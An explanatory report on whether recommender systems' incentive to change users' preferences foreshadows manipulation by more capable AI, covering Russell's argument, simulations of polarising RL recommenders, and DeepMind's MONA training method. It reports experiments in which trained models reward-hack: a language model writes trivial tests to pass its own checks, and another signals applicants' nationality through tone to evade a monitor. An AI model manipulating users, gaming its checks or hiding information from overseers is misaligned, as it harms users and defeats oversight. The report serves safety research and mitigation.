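# Whether Recommender Systems' Incentive to Change Users' Preferences Predicts Manipulation by Advanced AI

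## What a preference-shift incentive is and what is being extrapolated

A recommender system is software that selects which items a user sees, such as posts, videos or products. The large social media platforms train theirs on engagement, measured by activity such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. What people see partly shapes their tastes and opinions, so a recommender can increase engagement by changing what users want as well as by showing them what they already want. The extra reward available from changing users' preferences is the system's preference-shift incentive. Some AI researchers, most famously Stuart Russell, see this incentive as an early, weak example of what more advanced AI could have. They expect a more capable AI, able to plan ahead and argue in conversation, to change people's preferences far more effectively, because its training would reward doing so. Others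 think that training methods and human supervision can prevent this, or that social media feeds are too unlike such a system to be evidence about it.

### How an engagement-trained recommender works

When a user opens a feed, the system gathers candidate posts. For each post, a statistical model estimates how likely the user is to click, like, reply or keep watching. The system combines these estimates into a score, ranks the posts by score and shows the top ones. Training on the user's response then adjusts the model so that its estimates for similar users and posts are closer to what happened.

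Twitter published its scoring formula in 2023. The formula multiplies the probability of each kind of response by a weight and adds up the products, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* explains. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.20. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.35 and ranks above it. X, as Twitter is now called, still scores posts this way. It released new code for its main feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. The documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, describes a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, which predicts the probabilities used in the score.

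Platforms use engagement partly because they can measure it immediately for every post. A company may care about advertising revenue or about keeping users happy enough to return, but it has no good way to measure how showing a particular post affects either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, and treats it as a proxy for the company's larger goals. YouTube used click-through as its proxy until 2012, which led to a flood of clickbait thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time.

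### Two ways to score better

A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the phenomenon behind the second method, in which an algorithm's outputs change the data it later receives. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, for example if inflammatory posts drive moderate readers off the platform and the remaining readers are easier to predict. It can also happen because the feed changes a person's interests, and only this kind of change is a preference shift.

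In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u*, one for each feature an item can have, and the chosen item as a matching list *x*. The value of the engagement is *u · x*, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. If a user cares equally about sport and politics, *u* = (0.5, 0.5), a purely political post, *x* = (0, 1), has a value of 0.5, as does a post purely about sport. If the user's preferences move to (0.1, 0.9), the same political post has a value of 0.9. A system can therefore increase its reward by choosing *x* to fit *u*, which is good service, or by changing *u*, which is a preference shift. The reward depends only on the product, so it does not distinguish between the two. In *The problem of behaviour and preference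 manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) conclude that an observer cannot tell whether a system is doing a very good job or has changed its users so that it appears to be.

The literature often conflates users who are easier to predict with users who are easier to satisfy. A user who ignores every post is perfectly predictable, but a system trained on clicks gets no reward from them. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences produce more reward than others: the platform may have more content that matches them, and strong preferences lead to more engagement than weak ones.

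### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that content-selection algorithms are not particularly intelligent but influence billions of people. Their designers typically set them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the feed presents. Russell argues that the way to do this is to make users more predictable by changing their preferences, rather than simply to show them things they already like to click on, because a system can feed predictable users items they will probably click. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm has an incentive to make users' views more extreme. In Russell's account, the algorithm learns to change its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its own reward.

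Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, a factual claim that critics dispute. He then makes the extrapolation this report examines: "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do." A few pages later he calls the damage from social media a foretaste of what happens when people give the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than they are.

The extrapolation involves two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that existing feeds have changed what people want because doing so increased clicks. The second is that a much more capable system with a similar objective would do the same to much greater effect. If feeds have the incentive but have never changed people's preferences because of it, the second claim could still be true, but it would rest on theory and on evidence from other systems.

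Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the argument but adds that the algorithms learn to manipulate people in pursuit of a *long-term* objective. This matters because a system trained only to get the next click has no incentive to make users more predictable later.

### Horizon and myopic training

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe recommendation as an RL problem in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. The state is a record of recent recommendations and the user's responses, the action is the next item to recommend, and the reward is engagement. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor, γ, sets how much future reward counts.

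A reward that arrives *k* steps after an action has weight γ*ᵏ*. With γ close to 1, training credits an action for effects far into the future. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call this myopic training. The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts.

A hypothetical example shows how the horizon changes the incentive. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of ordinary posts. A provocative post has a 10% chance of a click, but it makes the user angrier, which raises the chance to 40% for each of the next ten posts. Showing it loses 0.2 expected clicks now and gains 1.0 later. Myopic training counts only the immediate loss, so it steers the system away from the post. Training that weights all eleven steps equally counts a net gain of 0.8, so it favors showing the post. The loss and the gain balance at a discount factor γ of about two thirds.

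Carroll and colleagues note that recommenders have traditionally been myopic, and a score that adds up the likely responses to a single post is myopic in this sense. But companies also use longer-term measures. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists session length and return visits per day among the outcomes they tune their feeds for, and Carroll and colleagues describe a growing use of RL to optimise long-term engagement, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

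### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

The claim that a system "has an incentive" to change its users can mean several things, and Krueger and colleagues provide terms for distinguishing them.

An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would increase the reward. In the made-up case above, the incentive to show the provocative post is present because the later clicks outnumber the lost one. This depends on the user and the measure of success, not on how the engineers train the system.

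An incentive is *revealed* if the training method would learn the behaviour at better than chance, given enough capacity and experience. Training the recommender with γ near 1 reveals the incentive to provoke. Training it with γ = 0 should keep the incentive hidden, although Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that this is harder to guarantee than it seems.

An incentive is *pursued* if the trained system acts on it. A system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the pattern is too hard to learn from its data, or because another behaviour earns more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans showed a system pursuing such an incentive in simulation. They trained an RL recommender on five artificial users, with thirty political posts per session, and designed the users to become more partisan when shown posts from the opposing side. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly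 the first quarter of the session learning their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and finally collected clicks by showing left-wing posts to the now more partisan users. Because the researchers wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, the result shows that RL can find and use such an effect, but not whether real users respond this way.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also offer a test for pursuit, which compares the trained system with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the trained system is exploiting its influence. This test is stricter than checking whether users changed. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a myopic recommender also drew its users' preferences towards one spot, though less than an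 RL recommender did, even though its training did not reward it for the shift.

None of this requires the system to represent preferences as such. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, the user's interests are a hidden variable that the recommender never estimates. Recommendations affect those interests, the interests affect later clicks, and the clicks are the reward, so training can strengthen the effect of recommendations on interests.

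### Preference shift, persuasion and manipulation

Someone who sees astronomy videos in a feed and ends up buying a telescope has had a preference shift, and will probably be glad of it. Krueger and colleagues say that people's preferences should change in response to good arguments and evidence. They add that removing a system's incentive to change preferences is different from giving it an incentive to *preserve* them, which could be worse.

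Persuasion is any change in belief, attitude or choice that communication causes, whether legitimate or not. It includes a doctor talking a patient out of smoking. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, in ways they would reject if they understood what was happening. A conversational system can do either in its own words, while a feed usually writes nothing and influences people by choosing what to show them. The sources sometimes use terms loosely. For example, Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably.

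Unwanted shifts are difficult to identify, so Carroll and colleagues instead define some "safe" shifts and flag large departures from them. One candidate for a safe shift is the way a user's preferences would drift under a recommender that picked items at random, which is a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Their measure compares the engagement that the user's chosen items received with the engagement those items would have received from the same user after only the safe drift. A large gap is a warning sign. Because no list of safe shifts is complete, the method will also flag some harmless changes, and it does not consider whether users approve of how they have changed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) focuses on that question. A meta-preference is a preference about what one's own preferences should be.

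### The premises of the extrapolation

The inference from feeds to advanced AI needs five premises.

1. The system's reward depends on the user's state, including what the user wants.
2. The system's outputs can alter that state.
3. Training credits the system for altering it.
4. Greater capability makes altering it pay more.
5. Nothing else prevents it, whether a design choice, an overseer or a more profitable way to earn the same reward.

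A system has an incentive to change a user's preferences if its reward depends on the user and it can alter the user. Training reveals that incentive when it gives the system credit for the reward gained this way. The system will then pursue the incentive only if it can find the behaviour and nothing prevents it. The argument also applies beyond feeds. Krueger and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise wherever developers train a system on human feedback, because the system can get better ratings by changing what the raters like.

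Russell and those who share his view accept all five, with a qualification on the last. He holds that nothing prevents manipulation by machines built to maximise a fixed objective, not that manipulation is unavoidable. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, but he lists avoiding an incentive to make human preferences easier to satisfy as an open problem even for those machines.

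On the containment view, the reward depends on people, and a capable system could influence them. The view is also compatible with greater capability raising the stakes. But on this view, training does not have to credit that influence, because developers can choose a short horizon, and overseers are a further obstacle because they can detect manipulation and change the reward or withdraw the system.

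Those who regard feeds as a poor guide accept that the incentive exists in principle but doubt that it has had much effect in practice. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum that quotes Russell's paragraph, states this doubt clearly. It expects a sufficiently sophisticated system to change preferences, but suspects that today's algorithms cannot change people enough for the gain to stand out from noise and from the larger gain of showing people what they already like. On this view, the premises about influence and credit are unproven for feeds, and feeds do not support the premise about capability. Equally, a feed that left its users' preferences alone would be weak evidence that a system able to hold a conversation would do the same.

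## The case that capability strengthens the incentive

If feeds have changed people's preferences only a little, that may be because they are bad at it. A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, usually scores each one by the user's next few actions, and works from a coarse record of past behaviour. People who share Russell's view expect more capable systems to escape these limits while developers keep rewarding them for people's reactions.

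Russell's underlying argument applies to any badly specified goal. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he holds that no reward function can include and correctly weight everything people care about, and that giving machines badly specified goals becomes riskier as they become more intelligent. A reward for engagement leaves out what users would think about having their preferences changed. A strong system could find many ways to exploit that omission that a weak one might miss.

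Kasirzadeh and Evans make the argument in causal terms, adopting a definition under which a system has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises its expected reward. A more capable system can bring about more things, so it meets the first condition more often. Where both conditions hold, Kasirzadeh and Evans expect an advanced RL system to learn to exploit its influence, though a given system may not.

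Greater capability also makes a system better at giving people what they already want, so the argument holds only if the extra reward from changing their preferences grows too. One reason to expect this is that there is a limit to how much engagement a system can get by serving fixed preferences. For a user with preferences *u*, the engagement value *u · x* is highest when the item *x* is the best possible match, and after that only a change in *u*, such as a stronger preference, can raise it. A weak recommender is far below this limit and gains more from better matching, while a strong one has little left to gain except through influence. This reasoning is more convincing for an entertainment feed than for an assistant that writes software, which can keep earning approval by doing the job better.

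### From choosing items to composing messages

A recommender can influence users only through the posts in its catalogue. If no existing post would shift a particular user's preferences in the direction that increases reward, the recommender can't obtain that extra reward. A language model can write the missing post, and in a conversation it can also answer the user's objections. Because it could also reproduce anything in the catalogue, its best option yields at least as much reward as the recommender's.

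Meta already trains a language model on clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which suggests new wordings to advertisers. The researchers collected past ads that differed only in their text and labelled the version with the higher click-through rate as better. They trained a second model to predict these labels, then used its scores as the reward to train AdLlama. In a ten-week test in 2024 with about 35,000 US advertisers, they randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

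The study compared two language models, so the 6.7% measures what training on clicks added, not the advantage of composing text over choosing it. The reward was also myopic, covering only the click on a single ad, and advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions. The study did not measure whether readers' preferences changed, and clearer ads could explain the extra clicks. It does show that a company can use people's reactions to train a system's wording at scale. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another ad-writing system with the same objective of maximizing expected click-through rate. Experiments on people have directly measured how persuasive language models are.

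Carroll and colleagues gave two reasons for a recommender to change users' preferences: some tastes have too little content to serve them, and strong preferences produce more engagement. The first reason doesn't apply to a model that can write for every taste, but the second still does.

### From the next click to long plans

Some kinds of influence, like the provocative post in the earlier example, reduce reward at first and increase it later. Training over a long horizon can reward them, but only if the system is able to carry them out.

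Planning ability matters because errors accumulate. Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if any step fails. If each step works 80% of the time, the whole plan works about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it works about 60% of the time. A modest improvement in predicting people's responses can therefore make a previously unpromising plan worth trying.

Engineers have started to use language models for this kind of planning. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) describes a system that prompts a language model to write an "influence path", a sequence of items that gradually shifts a user's interest towards a chosen target. A path from romantic comedies to war films, for example, might pass through wartime romances. The stated purpose is to help people discover new interests, and the designers choose the target. The work therefore bears on whether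 a model can plan a preference shift, but not on whether rewarding it for engagement would lead it to plan one.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) also studies preference shifts that designers intend. Sparr trained recommenders in simulation with rewards meant to polarise or depolarise their users. He is concerned about deliberate misuse, whereas Russell is concerned that a system trained to maximise clicks would learn such behaviour on its own.

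The ability to plan is separate from the horizon used in training, so a developer could still train a capable planner myopically. The argument therefore assumes that developers will want long horizons, as companies seeking return visits or completed long tasks often do. The theory of changing reward functions covers the more general relationship between horizon and influence.

### From coarse profiles to detailed inference

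It is hard to tell from click histories why people click. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. A recommender that records only clicks has identical information about both, but an article on federal politics will probably interest only Alice.

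A conversational system could tell them apart, since people explain themselves as they talk. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reviews evidence that language models can infer sensitive attributes from people's text and images, and personality traits from ordinary chatbot conversations. These inferences accumulate over repeated interactions. A system with an incentive to influence someone could use them to find an effective approach faster and with fewer failed attempts.

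It is less clear how much influence the inferences would add. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models over time, used summaries of earlier conversations and answers to questionnaires. The researchers told the model not to speculate about other attributes, so their results do not cover what a model could infer beyond what people had stated, which they describe as an important gap.

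### When influence pays

A hypothetical calculation shows how these changes interact. Suppose influencing a user takes *k* steps and costs *c* reward per step, because the system is not giving the user what they would like most. After that, the system gains *g* extra reward on every remaining step. If the reward from all *H* steps counts equally, the total cost is *kc* and the total gain is (*H* − *k*)*g*. Influence pays when

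*H* > *k*(1 + *c*/*g*).

With *k* = 10, *c* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.2, the horizon must exceed 15 steps. If the system becomes more capable and needs only two steps, the horizon must exceed 3. If developers chose a horizon of ten steps, the system would have an incentive to influence users only in the second case, even though its training objective had not changed.

Stronger effects raise *g* and subtler methods lower *c*, but neither can bring the threshold below *k*. In the first case, doubling *g* to 0.4 only lowers the threshold from 15 to 12.5. On these assumptions, the speed of influence matters most. Composed messages and detailed inference could both make influence faster, while training on longer tasks raises *H*.

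Oversight enters as an expected penalty. If overseers detect the influence with probability *q* and impose a penalty *P*, the condition becomes

*H* > *k*(1 + *c*/*g*) + *qP*/*g*.

The table uses *c* = 0.1, *g* = 0.2 and a penalty of 10.

| Steps needed (*k*) | Chance of detection (*q*) | Horizon must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 10% | 8 |
| 2 | 50% | 28 |

Good oversight can more than offset faster influence, but it has to improve as influence gets faster. To remove the gain over a horizon of 30 steps, overseers need to catch 30% of attempts when influence takes ten steps and 54% when it takes two. The formula treats detection as independent of capability, although a more capable system might hide its influence better and more capable monitoring tools might be better at finding it.

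The calculation shows when an incentive is present, but not whether a system will pursue it. Two early simulations tested this in systems trained with RL.

### A simulated feed that polarised its users

In work first released in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans gave a recommender three sources to choose from: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. The five users were strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right. The strong left user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Each opposing post raised a partisan user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side by a random factor, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on field evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they acknowledge that the rule greatly simplifies the effect.

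They trained the recommender with Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. They used its simplest form, with γ = 0.999, because it provably converges on the best policy. A more modern version might have settled on a harmless policy because it failed to find one with higher reward.

The trained recommender followed the strategy described earlier, making partisan users more partisan before serving their tastes. It did this symmetrically for left-wing and right-wing users. It served the centrist's existing tastes because nothing it showed could shift them in this simulation. The same strategy appeared with four users who were not part of the training, and again when the researchers repeated the training.

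The break-even formula suggests why. For the strong left user, each right-wing post reduces expected clicks by 0.3, and full polarisation adds 0.35 for each later post. In a 30-post session, influencing the user increases total expected clicks if it reaches its full effect within 16 posts. The recommender spent about a quarter of the session, or seven or eight posts, influencing the user.

A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as much total reward as the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the safety concern worse, because training produced a recommender that polarised users when a policy not designed to do so would have done nearly as well. A sceptic could reply that deliberate influence added little reward even in an environment designed to reward it. However, about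 a third of the random posts came from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarised partisan users somewhat. The comparison therefore understates how much of the reward came from polarisation.

They also considered rewarding the recommender for the engagement it would have received from a model of the user's original preferences. This removes the benefit of changing the user, but someone who became interested in politics independently would still see little of it, because the model would be out of date. A usable version would need a way to separate changes the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

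### Measuring the shift against a safe baseline

Carroll, Russell and colleagues tried to make that separation in a 2022 simulation. It represents each user's preferences and each type of content as directions on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two line up. Users start near 130°, choose from what the recommender offers with some randomness, and then drift towards preferences that suit the feed they have come to expect. The researchers made users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°. Moving users to 270° therefore produces the most engagement, which builds in Russell's idea that predictable users are more profitable.

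To estimate how users would change under a new recommender, the researchers generated 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each. They trained a neural network on 7,500 of these and checked it on the rest. The network received only the content on offer and the users' choices, which a real platform would also have. But for the main comparison of recommenders, the researchers used the simulated users' true behaviour and averaged the scores over 1,000 trajectories.

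They scored the recommenders on engagement and against two "safe shift" baselines, which were the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop under a random recommender. Each baseline score measures how much engagement the user's chosen items would have produced under the baseline preferences, so it falls when the user's preferences shift far from the baseline. The initial-preferences baseline is crude because a system trained only on it would try to stop people from changing at all. They therefore trained "penalised" recommenders on all three scores, weighted equally.

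| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL (γ = 0.99) | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Penalised RL | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The RL recommender produced 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but what its users ended up choosing scored about zero when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender scored 1.99 on the same measure, still far below the penalised RL recommender's 6.21, so a short horizon reduced the shift in preferences without preventing it.

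The penalised RL recommender also did better on both baselines than the penalised myopic one. In this simulation, long-horizon training caused the largest shifts when the objective was engagement alone and the smallest when the objective included the baselines. This fits Russell's view that the objective is the main problem. Penalised RL produced 30% less engagement than ordinary RL and 8% less than the myopic recommender, a reduction that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. A platform that had adopted RL to increase engagement would lose the whole increase and a little more.

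The results were less reassuring when the researchers scored the recommenders with the trained network, as a real platform would have to. The network estimated the ordinary RL recommender's value at 1.28 when judged by users' initial preferences, but the true value was −0.08. It estimated 2.05 when judged by the preferences users would have developed under a random feed, but the true value was −1.09. The network still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but it greatly underestimated how far the ordinary one had shifted users' preferences.

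The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting is like this. Users in their setting also had to pick something at every step and could not leave. The experiment shows that a longer horizon can produce larger preference shifts when profitable shifts exist, and that a penalty can reduce them. It does not measure how often profitable shifts exist in real feeds.

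### What later work has added

Some theoretical work suggests a system may not need much capability to change its users. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse users whose preferences move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. After a user with preferences *p* sees an item *q*, the preferences become *p* + η(*p · q*)*q*, rescaled to their original length, where η sets how easily the user changes. With η = 0.1, showing a user the same item ten times raises their liking for it from 0.5 to 0.83, and showing it twenty times raises it to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. The recommender can do this without a plan or a detailed profile, as long as it has an item that the user already likes a little.

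In such a world, greater capability would add little to the incentive, because a simple system already gets nearly all the available reward. The argument that capability increases the incentive is stronger where influencing people lowers reward at first or works differently for each person, as in the political simulation. Dean and Morgenstern also give an algorithm that keeps preferences roughly where they started, as long as the catalogue is varied enough.

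Other researchers have made the simulations more realistic. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Cornell and Meta, uses real data to set up a simulation of movie recommendations in which users' interests change. Its recommenders combined a high click-through rate with less harmful content better than the alternatives tested. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) replaces hand-written rules about users with language models. Each simulated user has a profile, a memory of past choices and a regular reflection step that updates its interests. This allows more varied behaviour than representing a user as a point moving around a circle, but the results depend on whether the simulated users' interests change as real people's do.

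Evidence from commercial systems is harder to obtain. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) tried to measure whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder over time for users to change their preferences. Only Amazon has the full data, so the study used a biased fraction of it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds some evidence that recommenders can learn manipulative behaviour and may have done so in practice. It says this is hard to establish because platforms keep their systems secret and have little reason to publicise a demonstration of manipulation, and because people disagree about which changes are harmful. Researchers can run controlled experiments more easily on language models, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies manipulation in those models.

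## The case that short-sighted training and oversight contain the incentive

Developers choose the horizon *H* in the break-even formula, and their choice of reward affects the gain *g*. Some researchers conclude that developers can contain the incentive to change people's preferences, because a system has that incentive only if its training set-up creates it.

One can hold this view and still accept Russell's diagnosis. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) opens with his example of a recommender that makes its users more predictable, and says that agents normally maximise reward "by any means necessary". It proposes calculating the reward differently, so that changing users' preferences no longer helps an agent earn it.

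### Removing an incentive and penalising a behaviour

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how an agent's action affects the world and how the world affects its reward. An agent has a *control incentive* over a user's interests, for example, if it could earn more reward by controlling them directly. This is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the action through the user's interests to the reward. In a feed, today's post affects the user's interests, which affect later clicks. Developers can remove the incentive by breaking either link. Myopic training breaks the link from interests to reward by not counting later clicks, while path-specific objectives calculate the reward as if posts did not affect interests.

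A penalty leaves both links in place and reduces the reward for the behaviour. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent would have to push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes. With a penalty of 5 for pushing, the short route would still earn 5, so the agent would still push. With a penalty of 11, it would earn −1, so the agent would take the long route. For a penalty to work, the designer has to know that pushing is possible, detect it and set the penalty above 9.

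Alternatively, the designer can calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path. The short route then earns nothing whether or not the agent pushes, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, because it has no incentive to keep the person in place either. A penalty would be easy to write in this example, but for users' preferences the designer would first have to specify which preferences are desirable.

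Penalties also depend on detection, and training against a detector can make detection harder. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware. If developers penalize the agent whenever a scanner detects the malicious code, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The paper compares this to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

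### How MONA works

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers would not want if they understood it. It is multi-step when it takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Provoking a user now to collect clicks later is an example.

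Ordinary RL favours the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected value of (γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …).

Here *s* is the current state, *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. Counting the later rewards lets training find long plans that nobody anticipated.

Myopic training keeps only *r*(*s*, *a*). This also leaves the agent with no reason to do useful things that take time to pay off. MONA therefore adds an approval term and maximises

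*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*).

*A* is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but its foresight comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from trying plans and seeing which score well.

In the earlier example, the provocative post lost 0.2 expected clicks at first but was worth 0.8 overall. Under MONA, the post's reward is −0.2 plus the overseer's approval. An overseer who expects the post to anger the user would give negative approval, and one who sees no benefit would give zero, so training steers the system away from the post in both cases. Now suppose an introduction to astronomy also loses 0.2 clicks, but the overseer thinks it will be worth 0.5 to the user over the coming weeks. Purely myopic training would steer the system away from the introduction, while MONA would steer the system towards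 it with a reward of 0.3.

The approval can come from human ratings, a model trained on them, or another AI model. It can be slow and expensive to collect, because developers can do so before training. The agent is also allowed to explain why its action is a good idea. But the approval must not depend on the action's actual consequences. If the overseer waited a month and approved of whatever had brought the user back, provoking the user would earn approval even if the overseer never noticed the provocation, because the approval term would reintroduce the later rewards.

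Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways an overseer could decide which actions to approve. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. This is restrictive, so they think overseers should often predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does next. Delegating that prediction to a market is riskier, because traders might realise that a hidden trick will earn a high reward and bid up its price, leading the overseer to approve the trick without understanding it. In the riskiest option, the overseer waits until the episode ends and uses the resulting reward as its approval, which is equivalent to ordinary RL.

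The paper's Theorem 3.1 expresses the benefit in terms of control incentives. When an ordinary RL agent acts, it has a control incentive over the current and all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has one over only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof follows the arrows in the diagram. No chain of arrows leads through later states to a MONA agent's reward, because later rewards are not part of what it maximises. Even a model that can set up a later reward hack gets no credit in training for doing so.

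### Three experiments

The DeepMind team compared ordinary RL with MONA in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from later steps counted when training earlier steps.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The researchers prompted the model to be a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

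After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the input unchanged. It scored well on the measured reward but badly on tests it had not written. The MONA model scored lower on the measured reward but solved more of the problem. This pattern held across ten training runs of each method.

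In the second experiment, the same model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while an applicant's cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4. Another copy of the model penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

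The model trained with ordinary RL scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the penalty. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. Given two applications identical except for nationality, it described the Welsh woman's finances favourably and warned that the English woman had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

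The penalty probably did not teach the model to hide the information. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and ordinary RL still produced the coded summaries. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. The experiment therefore shows that RL can find a channel that a monitor misses, but it is weaker evidence that penalties cause concealment.

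A variant of this experiment tested outcome-based approval. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training did not change, and used the score of the copy's decision as the approval. Multi-step reward hacking returned even though training was still myopic. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would make the rewarded decision. This is the team's closest result to manipulation, because one system learned to word its messages to steer another's choices.

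The third setting was a simulated 4 × 4 grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could hack this setup by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Agents trained with ordinary RL learned to do this, but those trained with MONA did not. At optimization horizons between those of MONA and ordinary RL, longer horizons made hacking more likely. MONA also corrected an agent that blocked the camera every time at the start of training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the team's published data for a neural-network version, that the final hacking rate was 91.5% with ordinary RL and 0% with MONA, and that the MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

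In the grid experiment, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task correctly. Adding random errors to the approval made the agent less reliable, though some longer horizons still gave good performance without hacking. No overseer has a correct solution to what a person should want, and none of the three experiments measured changes in human preferences. The experiments support the claim that myopic training blocks multi-step plans, but they do not show how well an overseer could judge influence on a real user.

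### What MONA leaves open

MONA does not prevent *single-step* reward hacking, in which one action gets a high reward it does not deserve. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a chatbot chooses a reply that matches the user's beliefs over a truthful one. The break-even formula also misses this case. It implies that influence is never worthwhile when *H* = 1, but only because it assumes that the gain arrives after the influence is complete. If a single message can change someone's mind and get a better rating for that same message, the gain arrives immediately.

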